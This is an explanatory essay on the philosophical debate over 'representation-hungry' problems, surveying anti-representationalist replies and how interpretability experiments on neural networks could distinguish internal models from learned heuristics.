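# Representation-hungry problems and whether deep networks solve them with internal models

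## What representation-hungry problems are and why they matter

A representation-hungry problem is a task whose target is absent or abstract, so the stimuli reaching an agent at the time seem insufficient to guide its behaviour. Planning tomorrow's breakfast is an example, because the agent can't yet see or smell the breakfast. The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio introduced the term in *Doing without representing?* (1994). They were responding to roboticists and philosophers who hoped to explain intelligent behaviour without supposing that anything inside an agent stands in for the outside world. Scopus lists 304 citations of the paper, and philosophers still disagree about what it established.

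An internal representation is an inner state that stands in for something. It carries information about that thing and guides behaviour towards it, even when the thing is absent. Most theorists of cognition believe that minds work by using these states. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan describes them as physical, so they can cause things to happen, and as having content, meaning that they are about something. A state with content can be wrong. If a squirrel's brain state has the content that a nut lies under the oak, but a jay has taken the nut, the state is incorrect and causes the squirrel to dig in the wrong place. A stone's warmth also carries information about the morning's sunshine, but the stone doesn't use that information and can't be wrong about the sunshine.

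The dispute over Clark and Toribio's argument concerns only cognitive representations, which are states below the level of awareness that scientists posit to explain how a creature does something. Facchin, in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, distinguishes these from public and mental representations. Public representations are things like paintings, stop signs and spoken sentences, whose existence nobody doubts. Mental representations are things like beliefs and imaginings, which people know from introspection. Some theorists think of cognitive representations as trackers, which respond to the presence of a thing as a smoke alarm responds to smoke. Others think of them as structural analogues, which resemble what they represent as a map resembles a town. An internal model is a structural analogue. It is a set of stand-ins whose relations match those of the task, and an agent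 can use it to work out what would follow from an action or a fact.

Anti-representationalism is the view that cognition, or most of it, is best explained without inner states that have content. In its most general form, it holds both that cognitive processes contain no representations and that the best theories of cognition do not mention them. Its defenders include enactivists, who understand cognition as an organism's active engagement with its surroundings, and ecological psychologists, who hold that the surroundings already contain the information a perceiver needs. When Clark and Toribio wrote, the main dispute in cognitive science had been between classicists, who compared thinking to the manipulation of symbols by rules, and connectionists, who modelled it with networks of simple units. The new sceptics questioned the assumption, shared by both sides, that there are internal representations,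 and they could cite working machines in support.

### Machines without an inner model

The robot Shakey, which engineers at the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972, is an example of what the sceptics were reacting against. Shakey moved around a room, avoiding blocks or pushing them. A camera captured the scene, a computer built a symbolic model of it, and a program called STRIPS combined that model with stored descriptions of Shakey's world to produce a plan, which the robot carried out. Some tasks took days, and Shakey worked only in a room that the engineers had carefully arranged to make the camera's images easy to process.

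Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built robots called Creatures that had no internal model or plan. Their sensors connected directly to mechanisms that produced behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* describes one of them, Allen, which had three such mechanisms. Avoid made Allen stop, turn and move on when an object appeared in its path. Wander sent it off in a random direction, and Explore steered it towards a selected target. The three competed continually. Avoid could interrupt Wander to prevent a collision, and Explore could suppress Wander to keep Allen on course. Allen's behaviour was flexible and looked purposeful, although Allen had no map of the room. Brooks's slogan was that such a robot can "use the world as its own model". Each movement changed what the sensors received, and the new signals produced the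 next movement.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made a similar case with a much older device, the centrifugal governor, which James Watt adapted in 1788 to keep a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. As the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and rise, and a linkage from the arms begins to close the steam valve. Less steam reaches the engine, the spindle slows, the balls drop and the valve opens again. A computational solution would measure the current speed, compare it with the desired speed and calculate a correction before adjusting the valve, whereas the governor adjusts the valve without any of those steps.

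Van Gelder used the governor to illustrate how cognition might work, as a set of quantities that continuously influence one another and that differential equations describe better than any list of computing steps. The angle of the governor's arms varies with the engine's speed, but van Gelder argued that this does not make the angle a representation of the speed, since many things vary together without one representing the other. To count as a representation, the angle would have to stand in for the speed, and calling it a stand-in adds nothing to the equations' explanation of the governor.

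Both examples are disputed. William Bechtel, and separately Jesse Prinz and Lawrence Barsalou, have argued that the governor does contain representations. The layers of a Brooks robot send one another signals that seem to amount to "go ahead" or "stop". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that whether such signals count as representations depends on which theory of representation one accepts, and those theories are controversial. Clark and Toribio avoided this dispute by granting that the machines did without representations and asking how much of cognition the machines resembled.

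### The absent and the abstract

The obstacle Allen avoids is in front of its sensors, and the engine's speed acts continuously on the governor's arms. Clark and Toribio found that in all the sceptics' case studies, the surroundings contained a stimulus that the machine could use where another design would have used a representation. These case studies included Randall Beer's simulated insects, whose legs and nervous systems Beer analysed using dynamical systems theory. Clark and Toribio then named two conditions under which no such stimulus seems to be available.

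The first condition is that the target is absent. It sends the agent no usable signal now because it is in the past or future, far away, merely possible, or nonexistent. Thinking about unicorns meets this condition, and so does wondering what would happen if one sawed through a tree from this side, since nobody has made the cut. Less intellectual tasks can meet it too. Facchin's example is a shopper who walks through a supermarket to buy beans for tomorrow morning's coffee. The shelves and the trolley are present and guide the walking, but the coffee does not yet exist.

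The second condition is that the target is abstract, in a sense specific to this debate. An abstract target sends signals, but they vary so much that no single signal marks it. Facchin's example is the property of belonging to the pope. The pope's ring, robes and staff look nothing like one another, and the light they reflect doesn't distinguish them from a jeweller's or tailor's other wares. An agent that treats them all alike must, in Clark and Toribio's phrase, bring "superficially very different inputs under some common rubric", and the inner pattern that does this looks very much like a representation of the property they share. Numbers, which philosophers usually call abstract, fall under the first condition because they send no signals.

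Clark and Toribio's own example is the social life of macaques. The support of a high-ranking female often decides a fight, and she tends to support monkeys that groom her. It is therefore wise for a macaque not to fight a monkey it has seen grooming her, and macaques often do avoid such opponents, even long after the grooming has ended. When they do so, the grooming is past and the female has not intervened, so the opponent's appearance alone does not seem to explain the behaviour. Clark and Toribio thought that a good explanation would, at first sight, have to include some memory of who groomed whom and some representation of positions in the hierarchy. High rank is also a social position with no uniform look or sound, so both conditions arguably apply.

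Clark and Toribio took their definition of representation from the philosopher John Haugeland, who counted a system as representational if it meets three conditions. First, it coordinates its behaviour with something that is not reliably present to it. Second, it does this by having something else stand in for that thing. Third, the stand-in belongs to a general representational scheme that lets the system produce other stand-ins for other situations, as the conventions of map-making allow for many maps.

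The governor fails the first condition. If the spindle is disconnected from the engine, the arms fall whatever the engine is doing, because they cannot track a speed that is not acting on them. The macaque seems to meet the first two conditions, if a trace of the grooming persists in its brain and produces the avoidance. Showing that it meets the third would require evidence that it stores alliances between other animals in the same way. Facchin objects that the definition is circular, because it defines a representational system in terms of a representational scheme, and that Clark and Toribio say very little about what a stand-in is. Both complaints are fair. The first two conditions are still useful without the third, because they direct attention to what happens inside a system while the thing it is dealing with is out of reach.

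### A modest conclusion and a strong one

In numbered steps, the argument of 1994 runs roughly as follows.

1. Brooks's robots, Beer's simulated insects and the governor show that some adaptive behaviour needs no internal representation.
2. In each of these cases the environment supplies a signal that can guide the behaviour directly.
3. Other behaviour has an absent or abstract target, for which the environment supplies no such signal.
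4. Agents succeed at such behaviour all the same, so the information they need must reach them somehow, and an internal stand-in is the obvious way.
5. Nobody has yet explained these successes without internal stand-ins.
6. A general rejection of internal representations is therefore premature.

This modest conclusion is about the current state of the evidence, and further evidence could overturn it. A convincing account of the macaques without representations would weaken step 5, and a series of such accounts would remove it. The strong conclusion is that no agent could perform such tasks without representations. It would require replacing step 5 with the claim that every possible explanation without representations must fail, and a survey of robots and steam engines cannot support that claim.

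Clark and Toribio present representation-hungry problems as an empirical challenge to anti-representationalists, not as proof that representations are necessary. They say only that the information in the environment is "prima facie" insufficient and that the macaques "prima facie" need representations. They later say that they do not find it "simply inconceivable" that object recognition, counterfactual reasoning and responses to abstract features might all be explained without representations. They argue that the case studies available at the time did not, "yet, at least", include the kinds of problem on which a defender of representations should rest the case. In the abstract, they complain that the sceptics' rhetoric went beyond their evidence, but they also call the sceptics' challenge important and recommend treating representation as a continuum of degrees and types instead of a yes-or-no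 matter. Facchin, an avowed anti-representationalist, also reads the paper as an empirical challenge.

Many later writers have drawn stronger conclusions from it. In a 2011 survey of embodied cognition, Robert Wilson and Lucia Foglia wrote that any adequate theory of intelligent behaviour without representations "faces insuperable difficulties", and they listed representation-hungry domains among the reasons. In *Representation-hunger reconsidered* (2014), Degenaar and Myin stated the strong reading as two theses, which they called widely accepted, in order to attack it. The first is that cognition of the absent "necessitates" mental representations as part of its explanation, and the second is that cognition of the abstract does too. The Stanford Encyclopedia's current entry argues that using the world as a model cannot explain thoughts about unicorns, because there are no unicorns in the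 world. This rules out Brooks's explanation of such thoughts but leaves open whether some other explanation without representations might work.

Clark's later wording may have encouraged the strong reading. In a 1997 book, Clark wrote that it is "very hard to see" how a system could reason about abstract properties without first assimilating the various inputs to a common inner state. This is more emphatic than the 1994 text, but it does not rule out the possibility. William Ramsey noted that the claim of necessity could also rest on definitions. If thinking and reasoning are by definition operations on representations, then describing a task as reasoning about the absent already assumes representations. That would make the argument valid but uninteresting. It also does not fit every case. For example, "avoids monkeys it once saw grooming a certain female" describes a pattern of behaviour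 without specifying what produces it.

Anti-representationalists have answered both versions. Some propose other explanations for representation-hungry tasks, and others deny that a task requires representations just because it involves something absent or abstract. Meanwhile, engineers have trained artificial neural networks that play chess, solve puzzles and write verse, and some of what these networks do appears to depend on things that are absent from their input.

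### Neural networks as test cases

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units with weighted connections between them. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by the weight of the connection, adds the results and a constant of its own, and applies a simple rule to the total, often "if the total is negative, output zero". A unit that receives 0.8 and 0.3 over connections with weights 2 and −1, and has a constant of −0.5, outputs 0.8. The weights usually start out random. During training, an algorithm repeatedly measures how far the network's output is from what the designers want, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter this error, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. The designers choose the data and the measure of error, but they do not write the procedure that the finished network follows, and often they do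 not know what it is.

A layer is a group of units that compute their outputs at the same stage. The first layer receives the input, which for a chess program might be a list of numbers recording which piece stands on each square. Each later layer works on the outputs of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the answer. A deep network has many layers. A layer's activations are the numbers it computes for a given input. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

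A hidden unit lies between a network's input and output. The designers fix what the input numbers mean, and training ties the output numbers to the task, but nobody assigns a meaning to a hidden unit. It acquired whatever role it has because that role helped to reduce the error. If a network contains stand-ins, they will be among the activations of its hidden units, usually as patterns across many units, since a single unit often takes part in several patterns. Hidden layers are also the natural place for a network to group very different inputs together, as an abstract target seems to require.

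A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, with nothing stored outside the network along the way. In the simplest networks, a pass has as many steps as there are layers, and the activations are discarded when it ends. Recurrent networks carry some activations into the next pass, which gives them a memory. A network that receives only the current chessboard and outputs a move in a single forward pass can't try out moves on the board or write down variations. Any use it makes of positions that might arise later in the game must therefore happen within its activations.

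A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A program selects a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a paragraph takes hundreds of forward passes. The words already in the text are present to the model as input, but a word it will produce ten tokens later is an absent target. If that later word influences the choice of the next token, something in the activations has to account for the influence. Language models can also write out intermediate steps and read them back before answering, which is called written reasoning or chain of thought. Once the model has written down an intermediate result, the result is no longer absent, because the model can read it from the text, much as Allen can detect obstacles in the room.

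Networks that seem to plan or infer therefore look like a test of the argument, and researchers can examine them more closely than they can macaques. Primatologists can watch a monkey avoid a fight, but they cannot record everything that happens in its brain and replay the encounter with a single memory removed. In a network, researchers can record every activation, try to decode what the network might be tracking, alter those activations, and run the same input again to see whether the output changes as they predicted.

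The two conclusions lead to different predictions about such experiments. A network that performed a representation-hungry task without a stand-in would refute the strong conclusion and give anti-representationalists the kind of example that, according to step 5, they lack. A network that built a stand-in and used it would support Clark and Toribio's expectation about such tasks, but it would not show that the task requires one. A task may also only appear to be representation-hungry. For example, a chess position may contain enough visible clues for a network to pick a good move by a heuristic, a learned response to features of the present input, without working out any consequences.

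Van Gelder's governor shows why decoding and altering a state are not enough to establish that it represents something. The angle of the governor's arms correlates closely with the engine's speed, so an observer could read the speed from the angle, and pushing the arms up by hand would close the valve. The governor would pass both tests, yet van Gelder denied that it represents anything. By Haugeland's first condition it does not, because its arms respond only to the engine's current speed. Stronger evidence comes from cases in which a network's inner state carries information about a move nobody has made or a word nobody has written, and the network acts on that information.

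## How anti-representationalists have answered the challenge

Anti-representationalists have made two easily confused kinds of concession about the tasks that Clark and Toribio described. Some admit that certain kinds of thinking involve content, which means their view can never account for those kinds. Others admit only that nobody has yet explained certain kinds of thinking without representations, so their view is incomplete but could still be extended to them.

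### Who has conceded what

The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin concede that some thinking involves content. Their book *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) defends radical enactivism, the view that basic minds have no content and that content arises only with shared social and linguistic practices. In a critical blog post, *Radicalizing Enactivism? Not Yet…*, Piccinini complains that they say "again and again" that linguistic cognition involves representation. According to Piccinini, they also argue that no naturalistic theory can explain how a state that merely carries information comes to have the content that words have. Piccinini objects that if that argument succeeds, they cannot explain the content they attribute to language users either.

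According to Facchin, radical enactivists concede that some cognitive processes involve content, but deny that physical items inside an agent carry it. Degenaar and Myin go further at the end of their paper. They suggest, but do not argue at length, that even the sophisticated thinking of language users might involve only public symbols. People would learn to think through exposure to speech and writing, and could later exercise the skill without symbols in front of them or in their heads. On this view, a person could have thoughts with content but no internal stand-in.

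Hutto concedes only that the work on thinking that does not depend on language is unfinished. In comments beneath Piccinini's post, he wrote that even if Brooks's robots prove that cognition without content is possible, they do not settle how much of cognition works that way. The book left the detailed explanations to others. Hutto's "wager" is that content will play a far smaller part in explaining cognition than most researchers suppose, if it plays any. Piccinini expects the opposite. Many animals store food in thousands of places and find it again, and Piccinini says the only explanations anyone has for such abilities involve representations.

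Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for work on skilled everyday action, may have conceded more. Schlosser, in *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency*, distinguishes radical anti-representationalists, who want to explain all human cognition without representations, from modest ones, who make an exception for higher thought and deliberate planning. Schlosser counts Dreyfus as modest and says Dreyfus "seems to accept" that planning requires representational states, but the evidence is indirect. In one passage Schlosser quotes, Dreyfus describes how past experience shapes the brain so that a roughly familiar scene sets off a suitable movement, which is an account of habit. In another, Dreyfus allows that the brain states involved "could be called representations", but only in a very weak sense.

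In *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition*, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018) adopt the hypothesis, which they call controversial, that our ancestors never needed to build or store internal representations. They concede nothing about content, but they admit that they have no full account of creative imagination or abstract thought. Facchin also admits that earlier replies failed to convince representationalists, but not that the replies were wrong.

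### The removed sideboard

Degenaar and Myin set aside every other reason for positing representations and ask whether an object's absence is reason enough by itself. They imagine a woman who has to walk around a sideboard to get through her hallway. After somebody removes it, she keeps walking the same curve, perhaps because the lights are off and she hasn't noticed. Since her walk may be exactly the same before and after, removing the sideboard cannot change whether the walk involves a representation. Degenaar and Myin conclude that absence alone does not turn a state that responds to something into a state that stands in for it.

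The example is less damaging to Clark and Toribio's argument than it looks, because their argument depended on whether a usable signal reaches the agent. In a dark hallway, no light from the sideboard reaches the woman, whether or not it is there. If she still avoids it, something she has kept from earlier walks is guiding her, and the two sides disagree about what that is. Comparing a walk by sight with a walk in the dark would bear on the argument more directly than comparing two walks in the dark.

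Degenaar and Myin anticipate a different complaint, that the case is contrived because people who avoid sideboards are normally avoiding real ones. They therefore turn to visual imagery, where the object is normally absent. On the view they describe, imagining a thing partly consists in re-creating the conditions one would be in while seeing it. Many of the same brain areas are active in both. People who imagine an object also tend to covertly make the eye movements they would make if they were looking at it, and random eye movements disrupt the image.

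The similarity between seeing and imagining doesn't settle whether either involves representations. If seeing means building up an internal picture, then imagining means reactivating it. But some theorists hold that seeing is a skill of exploration, in which a person sees a red patch by moving the eyes and head and being attuned to how the stimulation from the patch changes. Imagining would then be a partial and mostly hidden run through the same routine, without any picture. Degenaar and Myin explain in bodily terms why people can usually tell the two activities apart. When someone looks at a real scene, every movement of the body changes the stimulation, and a sudden flash grabs attention. Neither happens with an imagined scene.

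Degenaar and Myin conclude that if perception needs no representations, then imagery, understood as re-enacted perception, may need none either. They make a parallel case about abstract targets. Schlosser objects that the condition is hard to satisfy, because direct perception seems to require that the thing perceived be present. Schlosser adds that people deal with absent things in many ways other than imagery, including hypothetical reasoning and deliberation about the future, and that Degenaar and Myin do not indicate how to explain these. The eye-movement evidence fits both accounts, since either a stored picture or a re-enacted routine could drive the eyes. Degenaar and Myin do establish that anyone who wants to argue from imagery to representations must first show that perception needs them.

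### Remembering and what explains it

Farid Zahnoun objects that the argument from representation-hunger confuses what needs explaining with what explains it. When someone remembers a childhood home, the person's remembering is about the home, and this is what a psychologist wants to explain. It does not follow that the explanation must mention some part of the brain that is also about the home. Zahnoun suspects that people find this inference appealing because of an unscientific principle, that like causes like. A person's ability to think about absent things might arise from parts that are not about anything, just as water is wet though no water molecule is.

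Degenaar and Myin describe the same mistake in two steps. A representationalist first declares that anticipating, tracking and imagining are representational abilities because their objects are absent, and then defines any inner state involved in such an ability as a representation. They argue that no neuroscientific finding could then count for or against the representations, because the definition would guarantee their existence. The representations would also explain nothing, because the inner states would count as representations only through their involvement in the ability they were supposed to explain.

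Representationalists can avoid the mistake by describing the behaviour in neutral terms, as the macaque example allows. Schlosser also denies that they must prove representations are necessary. In Schlosser's view, they need only show that representations could explain an ability and that it is very hard to see what else could. Zahnoun's objection does not rule out this inference, but it does mean that describing a task as "remembering" or "planning" is no evidence about what is inside whoever performs it.

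### Judging whether a rod will reach

Some anti-representationalists have tried to supply the missing explanations. Clark had named thinking about the outcome of imagined actions as a representation-hungry case, and van Rooij, Bongers and Haselager (2000) tested an example in *The Dynamics of Simple Prediction*. Fourteen people judged whether they could reach a small cylinder on a distant table with a wooden rod. Each person stood 75 centimetres beyond their own maximum reach, held a rod at an angle, and answered yes or no without trying to reach the cylinder. The twenty-four rods were 57 to 91.5 centimetres long, and half were long enough. The experimenters presented them in increasing, decreasing or random order and never said whether an answer was right. Each person made 480 judgements.

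An obvious explanation is that people construct a model of the scene, imagine the reach and read off the result. Van Rooij and colleagues instead used an equation that other researchers had developed to describe how listeners sort speech sounds into two categories:

V(x) = kx − ½x² + ¼x⁴

Here x is the person's judgement, and V can be pictured as the height of a landscape on which the judgement rolls downhill like a ball. Changing k tilts the landscape. When k is between about −0.385 and 0.385, there are two valleys, one for "no" and one for "yes", and the ball stays in whichever it is already in. Below that range there is only the "no" valley, and above it only the "yes" valley. The valleys are called attractors because nearby states move towards them.

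A second equation links the tilt to the experiment:

k = λ + (N_no − N_yes)S

The term λ rises with the length of the rod. N_no and N_yes grow as the person repeats each answer, and S, which is never negative, covers characteristics of the person that the experimenters couldn't measure. If S is zero, the ball tends to stay where it is. As the rods get longer, the person keeps saying "no" for a while after "yes" has become possible, and keeps saying "yes" for a while when the rods get shorter again, a lag called hysteresis. If S is large, repetition has the opposite effect, which the researchers call enhanced contrast. A long series of "no" answers pushes k up faster than the rods lengthen, so the person switches early, and a long series of "yes" answers makes the person switch back early.

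The researchers excluded two participants who said "yes" even to the shortest rods. The other twelve switched at an average of 66.9 centimetres when the rods were getting longer and 70.7 when they were getting shorter. Enhanced contrast appeared in 66 of the paired up-and-down runs, hysteresis in 20, and a single fixed boundary in only 6. The model also predicted where each pattern would be more common. People tended to overestimate their reach and so gave long series of "yes" answers, which should have made enhanced contrast more frequent when the rods first lengthened and then shortened. It appeared in 37 runs of that kind and 29 of the reverse kind. Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that shifting attractors explain such judgements better than stable representational structures do. The later journal article, *A non-representational approach to imagined action* (2002), concludes more mildly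 that the judgements "can be understood" in this way.

The experiment shows that people's answers depend on their recent answers, which a simple account of consulting a fixed inner model would not predict. It is weaker evidence against there being any inner model. Because nobody measured S, the equations allow hysteresis, enhanced contrast and a fixed boundary, and predict only how common each should be. They also start from λ and do not explain how a person gets from the look of the table and the rod to a tendency to say "yes". An internal estimate of reach could supply λ, and repetition could then distort the answer. The task is also a mild case of representation-hunger compared with planning next month's journey, because the table and the rod were present throughout and only the reach was absent.

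### The 17.30 train

Kiverstein and Rietveld address longer stretches of time. Their central concept is the affordance, a possibility for action that the surroundings offer someone with the right skills, as a chair affords sitting. They add that affordances are nested. A library affords quiet reading for an afternoon, and a door handle inside it affords gripping for a second. Someone who enters the library is ready for both at once, and switches off a ringing phone because of the longer activity.

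Kiverstein and Rietveld use this to explain how someone in an office catches the 17.30 train home for dinner. The train is across town and hasn't left yet, so it is an absent target. But the person has a watch that affords telling the time, a door to lock and a familiar route to the station. Each short activity is tied to something present, and the longer activity of getting home constrains them all. They conclude that the person deals with the absent train by coordinating nested activities, and never has to detach from the surroundings and reason about a surrogate. On their account, higher cognition differs from lower cognition mainly in how far it extends through space and time.

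A harder case comes from the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro, who describes imagining his childhood home in New Jersey, including the Jimi Hendrix poster on his bedroom wall. Nothing in Shapiro's surroundings gives him the opportunity to look at the poster. Kiverstein and Rietveld answer that he pretends to do what he once did when he saw it, taking up the same states of readiness to act without carrying out the actions. Since they hold that perceiving the poster involved no representation, they see no reason why re-enacting the perception should create one.

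Kiverstein and Rietveld also consider the objection that Shapiro would need an internal model of the house to guide the pretence. They reply that a model carries information because its parts vary systematically with the parts of what it models. They say this relation holds between patterns of readiness and the affordances in the world, and conclude that nobody has to manipulate a model in the head. But when Shapiro imagines the poster, it is no longer there for his readiness to vary with. His readiness has to take the right form without it, and can take the wrong form, since they allow that he might misremember. They define a representation as a state that functions as a surrogate for something absent and can fail in that function. A state of readiness that keeps its form when the poster is gone, and can take the wrong form, comes close to meeting this definition.

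Schlosser has a related objection to explanations based on affordances. Affordances belong to present circumstances, but a plan made in the past can govern what someone does even as circumstances change unpredictably. The traveller's watch shows that it is ten past five, but not that dinner is at home tonight or that the traveller has decided to go. If the usual route to the train is closed, the traveller looks for another, and something has to explain why the destination stays fixed while the available affordances change.

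### Information in the surroundings

In a 2026 preprint, Facchin argues that the challenge rests on a false assumption, which Facchin calls the informational unavailability presupposition. It holds that, in general, when the target does not supply the information an agent needs, the rest of the environment does not supply it either. But even if a target sends an agent no usable signal, other things nearby may carry information about it, so the target's absence alone does not show that the agent needs an internal representation.

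Facchin's main illustration is Benedetta, who lands at Malpensa Airport on her first visit to Milan and wants to see the cathedral, some 60 kilometres away. She cannot see it from the airport and has no mental map of the city, so she follows signs, reads the metro map, checks her phone or asks someone. Other examples follow the same pattern. Bartenders line up glasses in the order of the drinks so that they don't have to remember it. Sudoku solvers pencil possible numbers into the cells, much as a language model can write out its intermediate steps. Some wasps chemically mark places they have already searched. Robots with no memory storage have learned to navigate T-shaped mazes, because their position relative to the walls preserves the information about which way to turn. Facchin adds a simple network that classifies sonar echoes.

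Facchin also has an alternative account of the macaques. Monkeys that groom one another spend time close together, so an observer often sees a high-ranking female near her allies. Dominant monkeys also display their rank in stereotyped ways that even untrained humans can recognise. A macaque could therefore learn to associate certain opponents with a dominant female without storing a record of who groomed whom. Students of animal behaviour normally prefer such associative explanations until someone rules them out, so Facchin concludes that the burden of proof lies with representationalists. A field experiment could rule out regular proximity as the explanation by showing that a macaque avoids an opponent after seeing a single episode of grooming between animals it had never otherwise seen together.

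A representationalist will ask why Benedetta follows the signs to the metro and not the signs to the toilets. She already wanted to see the cathedral when she landed, and no sign in the airport displays that wish. Facchin replies that this is a request for a non-representational explanation of her behaviour, whereas the paper aims only to show that the information was available. That reply is consistent, but it does not address her wish, which is the most representation-hungry part of the case.

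The words "in general" are also a problem. Facchin shows that environments are often rich in information, and dismisses dreaming and the unprompted recall of past events as exceptional. But Clark and Toribio were objecting to a universal claim, which a few exceptions are enough to refute. They can accept everything Facchin says about signs, glasses and wasps and still ask how a person lying in the dark works out tomorrow's route.

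Facchin also argues that anti-representationalists met the challenge long ago even if the presupposition is kept. According to standard representational theories of vision, the image on the retina is ambiguous. A sphere of a given size produces the same image as a sphere twice as large and twice as far away, so no signal marks the object's true size, and that size is an abstract target by Clark and Toribio's definition. Standard theories of movement hold that signals from the limbs reach the brain too late to guide an action as it happens, which makes the moving body an absent target. Ordinary coordination of sensing and moving is therefore representation-hungry by representationalists' own standards. Yet Clark and Toribio granted that Brooks's robots coordinate sensing and moving without representations.

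This argument challenges representationalists' loose use of "absent" and "abstract", but it treats two different tasks as one. Theories of vision are meant to explain how people recover the size and shape of things. Brooks's robot Allen recovered neither, because it only needed to stop when something was close. A representationalist can hold that recovering an object's true size is representation-hungry and that avoiding the object is not. Someone who finds that distinction strained could instead withdraw the concession about robots, which critics of Brooks already dispute.

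### Attempts to restate the problem

Schlosser thinks both sides have overlooked another representation-hungry capacity, planning agency, which is the ability to form long-term intentions, fill in their details and carry them out. For example, someone might decide in winter to spend part of April somewhere with beautiful beaches, later choose the place, dates and flight, and then go in April. Schlosser argues that even if anti-representationalists could explain how people deliberate about a holiday that has not happened yet, they would still have to explain what connects the decision with the actions months later.

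Schlosser then considers the available explanations. Re-enactment of the original deliberation is implausible, because a traveller who gets up early for a flight doesn't have to rehearse the reasons for going. Habit fails as an explanation because the holiday may be the first of its kind, even if calling a taxi and boarding a plane are habitual. A simple intention, such as inviting a friend to dinner the next time one sees her, might consist in a disposition to speak when she appears. But an intention as vague as going "somewhere with beaches" doesn't specify a particular action that a person could be disposed to perform.

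Some anti-representationalists say that people learn to plan by taking part in social practices and then internalise the skill. Schlosser asks what kind of inner state the internalised skill is, and thinks it must be either a disposition or a representation. The same question arises for attractors. If they are properties of the person and the surroundings together, they change too quickly to preserve an intention from winter to April. If they are states of the person, they must be stable, begin with abstract content and acquire more specific parts, and Schlosser thinks that such states would be representations in a strong sense. The argument is also a problem for the modest view, which allows content to plans but not to skills. People usually type or drive to carry out some plan, so defenders of that view have to explain how plans guide skills.

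Planning agency is probably not a new category. When the traveller boards the plane, the decision is in the past, and Clark and Toribio had already included the past in their list of absent things. The argument also assumes that an inner state must be either a representation or a disposition too crude to support planning. An anti-representationalist could answer that a sufficiently complex and changeable set of dispositions would be enough. Still, Schlosser describes what needs explaining more exactly than Clark and Toribio did, as a state that lasts through changing circumstances and becomes more specific as the plan develops.

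In 2025 James Grayot proposed to reformulate the problem around truly complex cognition. Facchin rejects this because Clark and Toribio spelled out what they meant by the absent and the abstract, and could have written about complex or high-level cognition if they had meant that. Facchin adds that anti-representationalists have already offered accounts of pretence, arithmetic, imagination and decision-making, which are complex by most standards. Matej Kohár, also in 2025, approached the problem through mechanistic explanation, which accounts for an ability by identifying the parts of a system, what they do and how they are organised. Facchin counts Kohár's work among the attempts to meet the challenge with mechanisms that contain no representations, and treats as open whether mechanistic explanations have any place for content.

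Enrico Petracca doubts that difficult tasks can be ranked by how representation-hungry they are. KLI's *New paper* (2024), a notice from the institute where he was a fellow, summarises his argument, which concerns social life. Social psychologists distinguish fast, automatic processes from slow, deliberate ones, and Petracca takes their models to suggest that a complex task may not demand complex cognition. Radical enactivists, working with social theorists, have also offered explanations of institutions that don't appeal to representations. Petracca concludes that either the usual hierarchy, which places representation-hungry cognition above simple cognition, is untenable, or radical enactivists have already explained the cognition at its top. His doubt applies directly to Clark and Toribio's macaques.

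### What one would expect to find inside a planner

Most of these authors wrote about animals and people, but their replies have consequences for any system that plans, including a trained network. If imagining is re-enacted perceiving, as on the view Degenaar and Myin describe, a chess network that takes a future position into account should pass through some of the same states as when it receives that position as input. Representationalists would expect the same overlap, so finding it would not favour either side. Zahnoun's objection rules out inferring the network's contents from the fact that people call its behaviour planning, but no prediction about those contents follows from it.

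The dynamical account makes a more distinctive prediction. If a choice emerges as the whole system settles into an attractor, there may be no separate part that carries information about a particular future step. Altering a few activations would then disturb the behaviour generally or not at all, but would not replace one intended step with another. Schlosser's account suggests instead that a planner should contain a state that forms early, persists while the input changes, and determines which smaller steps come later. Altering that state should change those steps predictably.

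Kiverstein and Rietveld expect a living planner to rely on patterns of readiness that involve the brain, body and surroundings together, but they do not claim this about computers. They argue that living things produce and maintain themselves and so have purposes of their own, whereas a computer has none and must be guided by programmed goals and internal representations. They could therefore accept that a chess network has an internal model without changing their view of people. Radical enactivists could accept that a network's states vary with future moves and still deny that those states have content, because a network trained only on chess has never taken part in a linguistic practice.

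If, as Facchin argues, environments usually supply the information a task requires, a network that seems to look ahead may be using a heuristic based on clues in the current position. If so, its performance should drop in positions constructed to make those clues misleading, even if the best move can still be found by working out the consequences.

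## How to tell an internal stand-in from a learned heuristic

A heuristic and an internal model can produce the same behaviour, so researchers have to look inside a network to find out which it uses.

### Nine rooms in a ring

Nine rooms are arranged in a ring and numbered clockwise from 1 to 9, with a door between each room and the next. An agent starts in one room and has to reach another by the shortest route. Nine starting rooms with eight possible goals each make 72 questions, and the answer to each is the direction of the first step, clockwise or anticlockwise. For instance, the shortest route from room 2 to room 8 runs anticlockwise through rooms 1 and 9.

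Suppose three agents must each choose the shorter way around a ring of nine rooms, numbered clockwise. The first has a table of answers for all 72 pairs of start and goal, and for "start 2, goal 8" it looks up "anticlockwise". The second has a list of the nine doors and the two rooms each one joins. It traces the route to the goal in both directions, counts the steps and takes the shorter way. The third subtracts the starting room's number from the goal's, adds nine if the result is negative, and goes clockwise if the result is four or less and anticlockwise otherwise. All three answer every question correctly, so we can't tell them apart by their scores on these questions.

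Now someone closes the door between rooms 9 and 1. For ten pairs of rooms, the shortest route went through that door (one pair was one step apart, two were two steps apart, three were three and four were four). The table has an entry for each direction, so 20 of its 72 entries are now wrong. The rule fails on the same 20 questions. The agent with the list gets every answer right once it crosses out that door and recalculates.

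The list is an internal model, because its entries are related to each other in the same way as the rooms, and the agent can use them to work out where a step would lead. The rule is a heuristic, because it goes straight from features of the question to an answer. Look-ahead means using information about later moves to choose the present one. The agent with the list does this when it considers rooms 1 and 9 before leaving room 2. Planning also requires the agent to form a sequence of steps, adjust it in light of its consequences, and act on it. For example, the agent might drop the route through room 9 when that route turns out to be blocked.

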